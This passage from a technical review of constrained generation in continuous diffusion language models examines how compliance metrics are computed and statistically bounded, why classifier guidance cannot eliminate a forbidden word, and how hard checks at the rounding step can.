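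Such a formula could supply an automaton's token probabilities with little compute, but 97% agreement is low for a strict format. If disagreements were independent, only about 16% of 64-token texts would match the full network's output at every position. The disagreements were also concentrated in numbers and rare words, which are common in data records. Du and Ma fitted the formula to finished vectors, but guidance would also need it to work on noisy ones.

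*How to Guide Your Language Flow* (2026) uses guidance in continuous models to improve the general quality of the text rather than to impose a pattern or format. It trains a small network on the language model's internal activations, which adds about 2% to the computation. The network has to learn its signal from examples, so a user could not specify a new format just by writing a regular expression.

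## Judging whether the text complies

Diffusion-LM scored 90.0 on parts of speech, measured as a percentage of words, and Diffinity scored 93.8 on word order, measured as a percentage of whole texts. To compare success rates, a reader has to know what each one measures and how the researchers decided that a text complied.

### What the percentages count

Under Li and colleagues' measure for parts of speech, a 14-word sentence with one wrong tag still scores 93%. If errors were independent and 90% of words were right, the share of 14-word sentences without any error would be

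$$0.9^{14} \approx 0.23,$$

or about 23%. The result depends heavily on the length of the sentence:

| Words right | 5-word sentences wholly right | 14-word sentences wholly right | 30-word sentences wholly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 23% | 4% |
| 93% | 70% | 36% | 11% |
| 99% | 95% | 87% | 74% |

The fine-tuned GPT-2 with beam search got 93% of words right. Its three-point lead over Diffusion-LM would become a 13-point lead on 14-word sentences.

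Real errors are probably not independent. One extra word early in a sentence moves every later word out of place, so errors tend to collect in the same sentences. A word score of 90% is compatible with any whole-sentence rate from 0%, if every sentence has one or two errors, to 90%, if all the errors fall in a tenth of the sentences.

For parse trees, the formula for F1 is

$$F_1 = \frac{2m}{g+t},$$

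where $g$ is the number of phrases in the generated text, $t$ is the number in the target, and $m$ is the number that match. A match requires the same label, the same first word position and the same last one. Take the tree of "The Twenty Two has great food" as the target, and suppose the model writes "The Mill has good Indian food". Both sentences consist of a noun phrase and a verb phrase that contains another noun phrase, which makes four phrases each, counting the whole sentence. But the shorter name moves the boundaries, so only the whole sentence matches, and F1 is 2/8, or 0.25.

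A text can also get a high F1 without having the right tree. If nine of ten phrases match and the tenth has the wrong boundaries, F1 is 90. Diffusion-LM's F1 of 86.0 therefore doesn't measure how many texts matched their whole tree.

Li and colleagues' other three scores count whole texts, but some of the tests are easier to pass than others. The single-span test checks only one phrase in the sentence. The semantic content test requires the exact value, so a paraphrase fails. The length test allows a difference of two words, so a text of 12 to 16 words passes when the target is 14.

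The satisfaction rate in *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* is stricter than a word score, because a text that misses its pattern by one character counts as a complete failure. Pass@10 is more lenient, since one compliant text in ten is enough. If every sample had a 20% chance of complying, pass@10 would be 89%.

The satisfaction rate and pass@10 can differ greatly. With token masking, GPT2-Large had a satisfaction rate of 0.5% on between-n patterns, which require an exact number of words between two given words, but its pass@10 was 10%. There were 20 such patterns with 20 samples each, so these rates correspond to two compliant texts out of 400, for two different patterns. GPT-2 often used up its token budget before completing the pattern. Pass@10 is the relevant measure for a user who can generate ten texts, check them and keep one, while a user who will take the first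 text needs the satisfaction rate.

### When the judge resembles the steering parser

A program can check exactly whether text matches a regular expression. Checking whether it matches a parse tree is harder, because a parser has to judge the text and may be wrong. Li and colleagues cite Kitaev and Klein's 2018 parsing work for both the off-the-shelf parser that judged the output and the parser they trained to steer it. The two are separate networks, since one analyses finished text and the other noisy latents, but they may well make similar mistakes.

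The steering parser and the judging parser may also share training labels. The restaurant reviews come with labels for eight fields, such as food type and price, but the paper does not list parse trees among them. The trees used to train the steering parser therefore probably came from an automatic parser. If the judging parser produced them, the steering parser learned to reproduce its errors.

Errors shared by the steering parser and the evaluation parser matter more here than in an ordinary test of parsing, because guidance moves the text toward whatever the steering parser accepts, including sentences it parses incorrectly. Suppose the steering parser finds the target tree in 90 of 100 guided texts but is wrong about ten of those 90. An evaluation parser that makes the same ten errors would also count 90 successes, while one with different weaknesses would count about 80.

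Kawar, Ganz and Elad (2022), in *Enhancing Diffusion-Based Image Synthesis with Robust Classifier Guidance*, describe a similar concern about images, which they credit to Ho and Salimans. Repeated steps along a classifier's gradient may work like an attack on the network that computes the quality score, raising the score without improving the pictures.

Shared errors are unlikely to explain Diffusion-LM's 68-point lead over FUDGE on trees. Its lead of about ten points over the fine-tuned model with beam search is less certain, because that model was not steered by a parser's gradient. A second judge with a different design and different training data would help, especially if a person then read the texts that the two judges scored differently.

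### Perplexity of the samples that comply

Kim and colleagues exclude failed samples from their perplexity averages, so when two methods succeed on different patterns, their averages cover different tasks.

Suppose two methods both write text with a perplexity of 40 for a benchmark's easy pattern and 90 for its hard one. The geometric mean perplexity of their compliant text is 60 for the method that always complies with both patterns and 40 for the one that complies only with the easy pattern, although the second method writes no better on either.

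The comparison with GPT-2 also shows how few texts can stand behind an average. On the between-n patterns, the satisfaction rates imply these counts:

| Model | Compliant texts out of 400 | Their perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Medium with masking | 1 | 1,946.8 |
| GPT2-Large with masking | 2 | 68.1 |
| Diffinity | 342 | 58.7 |

Kim and colleagues report that Diffinity has a lower perplexity than every GPT-2 model on the language patterns. The smallest gap with GPT2-Large is the 9.4 in this table, which depends on two GPT-2 texts.

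For Diffinity itself, leaving out the failures makes little difference because there are few of them. On prefix patterns, its perplexity is 66.5 for compliant samples and 67.4 for all samples, and on appearance patterns it is 58.5 and 57.4. Failures are more common on JSON, but the perplexity only changes from 23.4 to 24.8.

Comparing the two methods only on patterns that both can solve removes much of the problem. Kim and colleagues did this for token guidance, but they compared each method's best text per pattern, which favours the method with more compliant texts. If token guidance complied with a pattern once and Diffinity 19 times, token guidance's only compliant text would be compared with the best of Diffinity's 19. Averaging over all compliant texts for each shared pattern would be fairer.

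### What a test without failures proves

Suppose every text in a test complies. If each text has a probability $p$ of failing, independently of the others, then $n$ texts all comply with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this probability falls to 5%:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

| Texts, all compliant | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
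| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Twenty samples with no failures are compatible with a method that fails one time in eight. A single failure among the 20 would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 14% to 22%. For large tests with no failures, the bound is close to $3/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, so making it ten times smaller takes ten times as many samples.

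Diffinity takes 73.6 seconds per text with its smallest automaton, so generating 10,000 texts one after another takes eight and a half days. A bound of one in a million would require about three million texts, which would take seven years. Batches and more processors would shorten this, but the bound would still be above zero.

The number of different targets matters as well as the number of texts. Li and colleagues generated 50 texts for each of 200 targets, 10,000 in total. If all 10,000 had complied, the failure rate for those 200 targets would very probably be below 0.03%. But the model may be unable to meet some other targets, and 50 texts for one target are little evidence about another. With only 200 targets tested, we could conclude that the share of impossible targets is very probably below 1.5%.

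The same applies to Diffinity's pass@10 of 100% on 20 prefix patterns. Up to 14% of similar patterns could still fail all ten attempts.

### Classifiers that recognised patterns but could not steer toward them

A classifier's score can rise without a corresponding rise in compliance. Kim and colleagues trained three classifiers to guide Plaid toward text that matches the regular expressions in their benchmark. All three received the regular expression and the noise level, but the rest of their input differed, so that a poor choice of input alone could not explain a failure.

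The training conditions were favourable. Kim and colleagues trained the classifiers only on the patterns they later tested, using texts of the same 64-token length. Each pattern had 512 compliant examples. The non-compliant examples were either texts written for other patterns or compliant texts with a small change that broke the rule. Kim and colleagues added Plaid's own noise to the examples and drew equally from compliant and non-compliant ones to make about 240,000 training pairs.

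They measured recognition by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen compliant text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-compliant one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The table shows the results on the 110 language patterns.

| Classifier | Main input | AUC | Satisfaction (%) | Patterns met within ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Latent, Plaid's internal activations and token probabilities | 0.81 | 2.27 | 11 |
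| Latent only | Latent | 0.74 | 1.45 | 9 |
| With backbone | Plaid's internal activations | 0.79 | 0.14 | 1 |

None of the three produced a compliant record on JSON. With ten samples for each of 70 schemas, the formula for a test with no failures, applied here to successes, gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the true success rate on these schemas.

Guidance with the full classifier raised the average classifier score from 0.4 to 0.6. If these scores were accurate probabilities, about 60% of the texts would have complied.

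More accurate classifiers did not reliably give better guidance. The classifier with the backbone ranked texts more accurately than the one with only the latent, but guidance with it produced about three compliant texts out of 2,200, compared with about 32 with the latent-only classifier. The comparison is between single training runs, so the difference may be partly due to chance.

A classifier with an AUC of 0.81 can also be weak at the distinctions that matter most. Suppose half of the non-compliant examples were texts for other patterns and half were near misses. A classifier that ranked compliant texts above the first half every time, but above the near misses only 62% of the time, would have an AUC of 0.81. Its gradient could make a text broadly resemble the target without getting the details right.

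The classifiers may not have improved on unguided text. If unguided Plaid always met the word-length patterns for three, four and five letters and no others, its rate over the 110 patterns would be 2.7%, higher than the best classifier's. The actual unguided rate may be lower, because some patterns allow only letters, spaces and common punctuation, so a single digit would violate them. Checking samples from unguided Plaid against the same patterns would settle this.

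### Why Diffusion-LM's classifiers did better

Different measures explain some of the contrast with Diffusion-LM. Its score of 90.0 on parts of speech might mean that only 23% of whole sentences comply. But that is still ten times the best rate here, and its score of 93.8 for single spans is already based on whole texts. Several differences between the two experiments could explain the rest.

Kim and colleagues tested their classifiers at only one guidance scale, 2.5. Li and colleagues' settings correspond roughly to a scale of 10 for single spans and 2,000 for full syntactic targets, with three updates per denoising step. Dhariwal and Nichol also needed a scale well above 1.

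The equal mix of training examples may have weakened the guidance further. If $p$ is the classifier's probability and $z$ is the corresponding log-odds, then

$$\nabla \log p = (1-p)\,\nabla z.$$

At a score of 0.6, the factor $1-p$ is 0.4. If only one in 1,000 of Plaid's texts fits the pattern, and the non-compliant training examples resemble ordinary text, correcting for the true frequency lowers the probability from 0.6 to about 0.0015. This raises the factor to almost 1 and makes the gradient about 2.5 times as strong. The correction only subtracts a constant from the log-odds, so it would be easy to try, along with larger scales.

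**Labels.** Diffusion-LM's tagger learned from a label for every word, and its parser learned from a label for every span (a 14-word sentence has 105). The regular-expression classifiers learned from one yes-or-no label per text. That label doesn't show which word broke the rule, so the classifier must learn this from many examples.

The results for single spans suggest that detailed labels matter more in training than in the score. The score for a single span has only one term, but it comes from a parser that learned from every span. But Diffusion-LM's semantic-content classifier learned from labels for whole reviews and still reached 81.2%, so guidance can be effective without word-by-word labels.

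**Corpus.** Plaid's open web text is much more varied than restaurant reviews, and 240,000 pairs over 180 patterns is only about 1,300 per pattern. But Diffinity succeeded with the same model and the same patterns, so open text does not make Plaid impossible to steer. If the corpus is responsible, the reason is that it made the classifiers harder to train.

**Misleading gradients.** As with token guidance, training does not directly shape the gradients that guidance uses, so a small change to the latent may raise the score without bringing the text closer to the pattern. This could explain the rise from 0.4 to 0.6, but so could weak guidance from a poorly calibrated classifier.

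### What is known about misleading gradients

Sahu, Banerjee and Wu (2026), in *Provably Reliable Classifier Guidance via Cross-Entropy Control*, prove that a classifier can become almost perfectly accurate while its gradients stay wrong. They start from the true probability and add a small, rapid ripple along one coordinate:

$$\hat p(c \mid x) = p(c \mid x)\,\big[1 + \delta \sin(n x_1)\big].$$

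The probability changes by at most a fraction $\delta$, but the slope of its logarithm changes by up to about $\delta n$. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $n = 1{,}000$, the probability is off by at most 1%, while the slope is off by up to about 10. In a 50-dimensional simulation with $\delta = 1/\sqrt{n}$, increasing $n$ from 10 to 1,000 reduced the KL divergence between the true probabilities and the classifier's predictions from about 0.02 to 0.002, but raised the mean squared error of the gradient from about 4 to 300.

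Sahu and colleagues also prove that smoothness prevents this. If the classifier's first and second derivatives obey limits like those of the true probability, and its KL divergence is at most $\varepsilon^2$, then the mean squared error of the gradient is at most of the order of

$$\frac{d\,\varepsilon}{\sigma_t^2\,P(c)},$$

apart from logarithmic factors. Here $d$ is the number of dimensions, $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance and $P(c)$ is the share of all data that meets the target. To halve this bound, a developer has to cut the KL divergence to a quarter.

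The bound is larger for rarer targets. For a pattern that occurs in one text in 1,000, it is 500 times as large as for one that occurs in half of all texts. The proof also requires $\varepsilon$ to be below $P(c)/\sqrt{2}$, which for the rarer pattern means a KL divergence under 0.0000005. Exact formats are rare in web text, and a Plaid latent has 64 × 32 = 2,048 dimensions, so the theorem gives little assurance for classifiers like Kim and colleagues'. Their gradients may still have been good, because the actual error may be far below the bound. Sahu and colleagues add that ordinary deep networks may not meet all of the theorem's conditions.

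They tested the role of smoothness on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They trained two classifiers on noisy images. The classifiers had the same architecture except for their activation functions, which were smooth in one and had sharp corners in the other. Their accuracies were 86.7% and 86.1%, and their losses were almost identical. A separate classifier, trained on clean images, recognised the requested digit more often when the smooth classifier had guided generation. The small gap in accuracy can't account for much of this difference.

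Kawar and colleagues tried another remedy, adversarial training. They took noisy images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and altered each one slightly along the classifier's gradient until the classifier made a mistake or they reached seven steps. They then trained the classifier to label the altered images correctly, so a bad gradient affects the training loss.

Precision, the share of generated images that look like real ones, rose from 0.78 with an ordinary classifier to 0.82 with the new one. Recall, which measures diversity, fell from 0.59 to 0.56. When people compared 200 pairs of images, most raters preferred the new classifier's image in 61.5% of pairs and the ordinary classifier's in 31.5%. The improvement is modest, and the ordinary classifier already guided images fairly well. These results give no reason to think that adversarial training alone would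 raise a satisfaction rate from 2% to 90%.

Bad gradients can also come from a classifier trained without noise. Vaeth, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Classifier Guidance for Non-robust Classifiers*, trained one on clean photographs of faces. Its accuracy fell to chance less than a quarter of the way through the steps that add noise. Applying it to the denoiser's prediction of the clean image restored much of the accuracy, but the gradient still changed too abruptly from one step to the next. A moving average over many steps made the gradient much steadier.

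Kim and colleagues trained on noisy examples, so a lack of noise in training cannot explain their result. Their gradients could still have been unstable for other reasons, and a moving average would be easy to try.

Kim and colleagues tested only one explanation for the failure, that the classifiers lacked information about Plaid's internal state. Giving the classifiers more of this information did not solve the problem. The researchers did not vary the guidance scale, the kind of label, the corpus or the smoothness of the classifier. The image studies show that smoother or adversarially trained classifiers can guide better, but not that rough gradients caused this failure.

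The automata behind Diffinity could be used to test the effect of labels directly. An automaton gives its state after every token of a training text, which provides 64 labels instead of one. A classifier could be trained to predict those states from Plaid's latents, using the same patterns and the same open text as before. If it guided well, the single yes-or-no label would probably be the reason the earlier classifier guided poorly.

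## Forbidding a word: why guidance does not bring its probability to zero

Guidance can also steer text away from a word. If $p(c \mid x_t)$ is the probability that the text has some property $c$, then $1 - p(c \mid x_t)$ is the probability that it doesn't, and the gradient of $\log(1 - p(c \mid x_t))$ points toward text without $c$. Gulrajani and Hashimoto call this negation and include it in Plaid's token guidance.

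One of the paper's example samples had to contain "Donald" but not "Trump". In it, the government hires a "Donald V. Davis", a former aide to a senator, and "Trump" does not appear. The example that only had to contain "Donald" is about "Donald Trump's executive order" on immigration. The contrast suggests that negation can work, but both samples are hand-picked, and some texts about a Donald would lack "Trump" even without guidance.

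### A push that fades as it succeeds

Write $p$ for the probability of the forbidden word. The chain rule gives

$$\nabla \log(1-p) = -\frac{\nabla p}{1-p} = -\frac{p}{1-p}\,\nabla \log p.$$

The gradient for forbidding the word is therefore the gradient for requiring it, reversed and multiplied by $p/(1-p)$. This factor is 9 at $p = 0.9$, 1 at $p = 0.5$ and about 0.01 at $p = 0.01$.

The same contrast appears in the gradient with respect to the network's raw output for the word, which is $1-p$ when a user requires the word and $-p$ when a user forbids it. At a probability of 0.01, guidance pushes toward a required word with a strength of 0.99 and away from a forbidden one with a strength of 0.01.

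With an ideal denoiser, the fading is correct. In the toy embeddings, "cheap" is at (1, 0) and "good" is at (0, 1). If "cheap" is forbidden, guidance at a scale of 1 moves both (0.7, 0.3) and (0.01, 0.99) to (0, 1). The second prediction needs only a small shift because little of "cheap" is left in it.

Forbidding a word leaves no margin for the denoiser's errors. If the denoiser underestimates a forbidden word's probability, guidance barely pushes against the word until it has become likely, and by then few denoising steps may remain. When a required word is underestimated, guidance pushes strongly toward it until it appears.

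Combining two targets, as in the "Donald" sample, adds a difficulty. Suppose 5% of the model's texts mention a Donald, four fifths of those also mention Trump, and another 2% of texts mention Trump without Donald, so that 6% mention Trump in total. Early in generation, the negation factor is about 0.06, so guidance pushes toward "Donald" but hardly away from "Trump". Once the text has settled on "Donald", the probability of "Trump" is 0.8 and the factor is 4. A score for the joint target, "Donald" without "Trump", would favour other Donalds from the start, but the sum of the two gradients does not because it treats the two conditions as independent.

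### What "nowhere" means for the score

A ban on a word covers every position in the text. Gulrajani and Hashimoto define negation for a single property and do not specify how it combines positions. Their score for a word "anywhere" averages its probability over all $L$ positions, so the most direct reading of "nowhere" is

$$\log\left(1 - \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p_i\right),$$

where $p_i$ is the word's probability at position $i$. Whether Plaid's program computes this is a question for its code, but the formula would make a very weak ban. If the word is certain at one of 64 positions and absent elsewhere, the average is 1/64 and the score is −0.016. At a scale of 1, guidance would make texts with one occurrence only 1.6% less common relative to texts with none. At a scale of 2.5 the reduction would be 3.9%, and halving them would take a scale of about 44.

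If positions are independent, the probability that the word is absent everywhere is the product of $(1-p_i)$ over all positions. This product is zero if the word is certain at any position. The table compares how strongly the two scores push down the network's raw output for the word at one position when the word's probability is zero at every other position.

| Probability of the word at the position | Push, one minus the average | Push, product over positions |
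|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0014 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.0039 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.0014 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.00016 | 0.99 |

With the average, the push is weak throughout and nearly disappears once the word is almost certain, which is when the ban matters most.

An automaton gives the product directly. The two-state automaton for a required word works if it accepts only texts that end in the state "not yet seen". It also covers every tokenization of the word, whereas negating a single token does not rule out the other tokenizations. Diffinity could use such an automaton, although no type of language pattern in its benchmark consists only of a ban.

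### Why some probability remains

A better score makes the forbidden word rarer but does not exclude it. The argument has five steps:

1. A guided denoising step draws the next latent from a Gaussian with mean $\mu + s\sigma^2 g$ and variance $\sigma^2$, where $g$ is the gradient of the score and $s$ is the guidance scale.
2. The network turns its raw outputs into probabilities with a softmax, which never gives exactly 0 or 1. The gradient is therefore finite, and so is the shift in the mean.
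3. A Gaussian has positive density at every point, wherever its centre lies.
4. The forbidden word wins at rounding in a whole region of vectors. If rounding picks the nearest embedding, the region includes every vector closer to the word's embedding than half the distance to the next one.
5. A positive density over a region with positive volume gives a positive probability. The last noisy step can therefore land in the region, and rounding then writes the word.

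The forbidden word's probability is above zero wherever the latent was before the last draw, so it doesn't matter how well guidance worked earlier. A larger guidance scale moves the centre further from the word's region and lowers the probability, but not to zero.

### What the argument assumes

The sampler has to add noise late in the process. Plaid does, since its final latent still contains a little noise by design. Gulrajani and Hashimoto round with the full network, which takes the whole sequence into account, so that denoising can stop while some noise remains.

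Diffusion-LM's formula adds no noise in the last step, so we apply the argument one step earlier, to the latents from which the denoiser would produce the forbidden word. If the word scores clearly higher than every other word from one such latent, it also scores highest from all latents close enough to it, because the network is continuous and a tiny change in its input changes the scores only slightly. These latents again form a region with positive volume.

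Diffusion-LM also applies guidance after drawing the noise, so the result is no longer a shifted Gaussian. Each of its three Adagrad updates can move a coordinate by at most the learning rate, so at a rate of 0.05 the total movement is at most 0.15. If a latent is too deep inside the word's region for the updates to move it out, it stays there. Much stronger updates could in principle move every latent out of a small region, so the size of the region matters for this kind of guidance.

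Rounding must also be able to select the forbidden word. If it compares inner products instead of distances, it may never select a word whose embedding is surrounded by those of other words. But the model could not produce such a word without guidance either, so there would be no need to forbid it.

The geometric argument is unnecessary if the software samples each token at rounding instead of taking the most probable one, because the softmax gives every word a positive probability at every position. *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* formally describes Diffinity as sampling tokens this way, but the program takes the most probable token.

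The noise must be truly Gaussian, but computer-generated noise is only approximately so. The common Box–Muller formula, using 32-bit random numbers, never produces a value more than about 6.7 standard deviations from the mean, so a region further away could have a probability of exactly zero. The formula can still produce values three or five standard deviations away, so this limit doesn't rule out regions at those distances.

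### One position worked by hand

Let the latent at one position be a single number. The allowed word has its embedding at −1 and the forbidden word at +1, so the boundary is at 0. The last step adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. The chance of crossing the boundary depends on how far guidance has moved the mean:

| Mean after guidance | Distance to the boundary, in standard deviations | Chance of the word at one position | Chance in a 64-token text |
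|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 2 | 0.023 | 77% |
| −0.6 | 3 | 0.00135 | 8.3% |
| −0.8 | 4 | 0.00003 | 0.2% |
| −1.0 | 5 | 0.0000003 | 18 in a million |
| −1.2 | 6 | 0.000000001 | 1 in 16 million |

The last column assumes that all 64 positions have the same mean and independent noise. At −0.6, the mean is much closer to the allowed word than to the forbidden one, so a single position rarely produces the forbidden word. One text in twelve still contains it, because it can appear at any of the 64 positions.

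Real embeddings have more dimensions, but the calculation is the same along the line joining the two words. Adding more words can only shrink the forbidden word's region, which lowers its probability.

### Samplers that add no noise after the start

Some samplers are deterministic after they draw the initial latent at random, so the argument about the last noisy step does not apply to them. Whether they can produce the forbidden word depends on whether any initial latent leads to it.

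A sampler that follows a smooth flow exactly can still produce the forbidden word. Suppose the velocity of the latent, including the guidance, is finite, varies smoothly and does not grow too fast far from the centre. Then paths never meet, and each can be traced backward. The starting points of all paths that end in the forbidden region form a set with positive volume, so the initial Gaussian assigns it positive probability.

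In practice, samplers approximate the flow with a finite number of steps. A large step can merge paths or jump across a region, so a particular sampler might never reach the forbidden word, whatever its starting point. The word's probability would then be exactly zero, but this would have to be proved for that sampler, model and score.

### What exact conditioning would require

Probability theory does have a way of conditioning a random process on its outcome so that the outcome is certain. It is called Doob's h-transform. Guo, Tang and Xu (2026), in *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint*, work it out for diffusion models. Let $h(t, x)$ be the probability that the finished sample will satisfy the constraint if the unguided model continues from latent $x$ at time $t$. Here time runs from 0, at pure noise, to $T$, at the finished sample. By Bayes' rule, the exact conditional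 process multiplies the probability of every move from $x$ to $x'$ by

$$\frac{h(\text{later time},\, x')}{h(\text{current time},\, x)}.$$

In the one-dimensional example with a mean of −0.6, $h$ is 1 for final latents below 0 and 0 for those above. Before the last step, $h$ is 0.99865. The exact step therefore removes the part of the Gaussian above 0 and multiplies the rest by 1.00135.

Shifting the mean of a Gaussian cannot cut off its tail. If guidance uses the true gradient of $\log h$ at a scale of 1, it moves the mean from −0.6 to −0.6009, and the chance of the forbidden word falls only from 0.00135 to 0.00133. Moving the mean to −1 in this step would take a scale of about 450. Even the true gradient is therefore not enough when the steps are large, because guidance replaces the exact reweighting with a linear approximation.

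In the limit of infinitely many tiny steps, the cut becomes a continuous push. Guo and colleagues write the conditioned process as

$$dY_t = \left[\bar f(t, Y_t) + \bar g(t)^2\,\nabla \log h(t, Y_t)\right]dt + \bar g(t)\,dB_t,$$

where $\bar f$ is the pretrained model's own drift, $\bar g$ sets the noise level and $B_t$ is random (Brownian) motion. This has the same form as classifier guidance in continuous time. They prove that with the exact $h$, the finished sample follows the model's own distribution restricted to samples that satisfy the constraint, so a violation has probability zero.

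The exact result also requires changing the initial noise slightly to favour starting points that are more likely to lead to compliant text. Without this change, all the finished samples would still comply, but some compliant texts would be slightly too common.

*A framework for conditional diffusion modelling with applications in motif scaffolding* (2023), which concerns protein design, and *DEFT* (2024) use the same transform to make samples match a given observation exactly.

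The push that excludes the word with certainty behaves very differently from the gradient of a smooth score. The table gives the strength of this push toward the allowed side, $|\nabla \log h|$, for a latent that moves purely at random around the boundary at 0. The remaining noise is the standard deviation of the latent's remaining movement.

| Remaining noise | At −0.1 (allowed side) | At 0 (boundary) | At +0.1 (forbidden side) |
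|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 5.7 |
| 0.02 | 0.00007 | 40 | 259 |
| 0.002 | 0 (to any practical precision) | 399 | 25,010 |

As the noise runs out, the push vanishes on the allowed side and grows without limit at the boundary and beyond it. The conditioned latent may cross into the forbidden region while time remains, but the push then grows strong enough to bring it back before the end. One of Guo and colleagues' theorems assumes a bound on the push that grows in proportion to $1/(T-t)$, where $T-t$ is the time left. The last column of the table grows at the same rate.

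Without this unlimited growth, guidance can make a forbidden word very unlikely but cannot rule it out. Girsanov's theorem describes how an added drift changes the probabilities of random paths. If the added drift stays within a fixed limit until the end, every event that was possible before remains possible. Taking more and smaller steps therefore does not let ordinary guidance bring the word's probability to zero. In their proof for the exact $h$, Guo and colleagues can apply the theorem only up to a time before the end, and must then take a limit.

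The transform also requires a sampler that adds noise. *h-Flow* (2026), which applies these ideas to image editing, points out that the transform is undefined without noise, because each latent then has only one possible successor. Whether a latent leads to a compliant text is then already determined, so $h$ is 1 or 0 and its logarithm provides no useful gradient.

### Why an approximate score falls short

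No one can compute the exact $h$ for a large language model, because it depends on every output the model might still produce from a noisy latent. The survey *Geometry and Stochastic Analysis of Flow and Diffusion Models* (2026) treats every practical method as an approximation of $h$. It describes guidance as a "controlled departure from the h-transform", and its open problems include identifying the distribution that guidance actually samples from.

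The approximations replace the unknown distribution of finished samples with a simpler one. In image reconstruction, as *DEFT* explains, the simpler distribution is often a Gaussian, and the resulting methods are not guaranteed to match the observation. For text, token guidance and Diffinity use the token distribution at each position. The Diffinity paper argues that its sampler inherits the convergence properties of exact conditional diffusion, but the standard convergence results assume the exact gradient.

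Guo and colleagues propose to learn $h$ from the model itself. For a forbidden word, their first method would work as follows. A developer generates many unguided texts, stores the latents along the way and labels each run by whether its final text avoids the word. A network then learns to predict the label from a latent and its time, and the developer uses the gradient of the logarithm of its prediction as guidance. Training uses squared error:

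$$\min_{\ell}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\int_0^T \big(\ell(t, Y_t) - \mathbf{1}(Y_T \in S)\big)^2\,dt\right],$$

where $\ell$ is the network's prediction, $S$ is the set of allowed outcomes and $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 for an allowed outcome and 0 otherwise.

Accurate predictions can still have bad gradients, as Sahu and colleagues also showed for classifiers. The second method therefore trains another network on the gradient itself. Over a short time $\delta$, it compares the change in the predicted $h$ with the change in each coordinate $k$ of the latent:

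$$\frac{\big(h_{t+\delta} - h_t\big)\big(Y^{k}_{t+\delta} - Y^{k}_t\big)}{\bar g(t)^2\,\delta} \approx \partial_k h.$$

If $h$ tends to rise when a coordinate rises, the slope in that coordinate is positive. Each measurement is very noisy, but the network averages over many of them. Dividing the learned gradient by the learned $h$ gives the push.

Although the paper is about hard constraints, its guarantee for the learned versions is weaker than certainty. Suppose the learned push differs from the exact one by at most $\eta$ everywhere. Since the exact process never violates the constraint, the paper's bound on the distance between the two distributions also limits the chance of a violation:

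$$P(\text{violation}) \le \frac{\eta\,g_{\max}\sqrt{T}}{2}.$$

Here $g_{\max}$ is the largest noise level. With $g_{\max} = T = 1$, an error of 0.1 allows a violation rate of up to 5%, and limiting the rate to one in a million requires an error below 0.000002. The real rate may be much lower than the bound.

The condition on $\eta$ is also difficult to meet. A network with bounded output cannot stay within a fixed distance of a push that grows without limit, so its error is unbounded near the boundary as generation ends. Guo and colleagues note that their proof needs only a small average squared error along the conditioned paths at every time. They conjecture that sufficiently flexible networks can learn the push at every point. For a sharp boundary between two words, learning it looks hardest in the last steps, just before the latent becomes a word.

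### When a small probability is small enough

A positive probability can be too small to matter to some users, such as one who wants to avoid an overused adjective. In the example, one text in 16 million contains the forbidden word at six standard deviations, and about one in 12 billion at seven. If the embeddings lie far apart compared with the final noise, the last step may contribute even less.

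The positive-probability argument therefore does not explain the failure rates that researchers observe. Diffinity misses its pattern in almost a third of JSON samples, far more than a tail at five standard deviations would produce. Most of those failures probably arise earlier, when the noise is high, the score is least accurate and the text takes its general shape. A more accurate score and more steps could remove many of them.

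A small failure probability is hard to verify. The figure of 18 in a million holds only if the mean is at −1 at every position of every text. Suppose that in 0.1% of texts, guidance instead leaves the mean at one position at −0.2, one standard deviation from the boundary. The word then appears in about 16% of those texts, and the overall rate rises from 18 to 177 in a million. A few weak spots can thus cause almost all the failures, and a test with thousands of samples may contain none of them.

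The acceptable rate also depends on how much text the system writes and how much harm a failure would cause. At a rate of 18 in a million, a service that generates ten million texts a day would print the forbidden word about 180 times a day. That is harmless if the word is forbidden for reasons of style, but not if it names someone a court has ordered the service not to identify.

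## Adding a hard check when something must never appear

Guidance leaves a forbidden word with some probability because the last random draw can still land in that word's region. A hard constraint therefore needs a step after the last draw that blocks any remaining violations. The system can exclude forbidden tokens at rounding, choose the best permitted sequence as a whole, or check the finished text and discard it if it fails. It can also move the latent into a permitted region during generation.

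### Striking out tokens at rounding

To ban a set of tokens $B$, the software leaves them out when it rounds each position to its most probable token:

$$\hat w_i = \arg\max_{w \notin B}\ p_\theta(w \text{ at position } i \mid x_0).$$

This is the same token masking used in autoregressive models, but applied once at the end instead of at every new token. No token in $B$ can appear, even if the latent gives it a high score. The mask adds negligible computation and works with any continuous model that ends with token probabilities. For example, it could be applied in the final pass of Embedded Language Flows, the model from *ELF* (2026).

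Blocking a word at the rounding step can make the text worse, because the rest of the sentence has already formed around that word. Suppose the vectors would round to "an expensive restaurant", but the user has banned "expensive". If the next candidate is "pricey", the output becomes "an pricey restaurant". Guidance during denoising makes such mismatches less likely, because the other positions can still change to fit a different word.

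Work on images also suggests enforcing a constraint before the last denoising step. *Deep Generative Models with Hard Linear Equality Constraints* (2025) found that enforcing one only in the last step made every sample comply but did not improve the images. It then enforced the constraint at earlier steps too.

### Banning a word instead of a token

A word ban has to apply to the characters that the tokens spell together, which an automaton aligned with the tokenizer can check. If only the token "cat" is banned, rounding can still produce "ca" followed by "t". Banning those two tokens as well would block too many other words, because "ca" may also begin "candle" and "t" ends many words.

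The rule also has to be written carefully. A ban on the letters "cat" in a row also blocks "education", and a ban on "cat" between two spaces misses "cat" before a comma. An automaton blocks exactly the strings its author describes, so capitals, plurals and spaced-out letters get through unless the author includes them. It also doesn't block other wordings with the same meaning. If a court has forbidden a service from naming someone, "the mayor's eldest son" may identify the person just as well.

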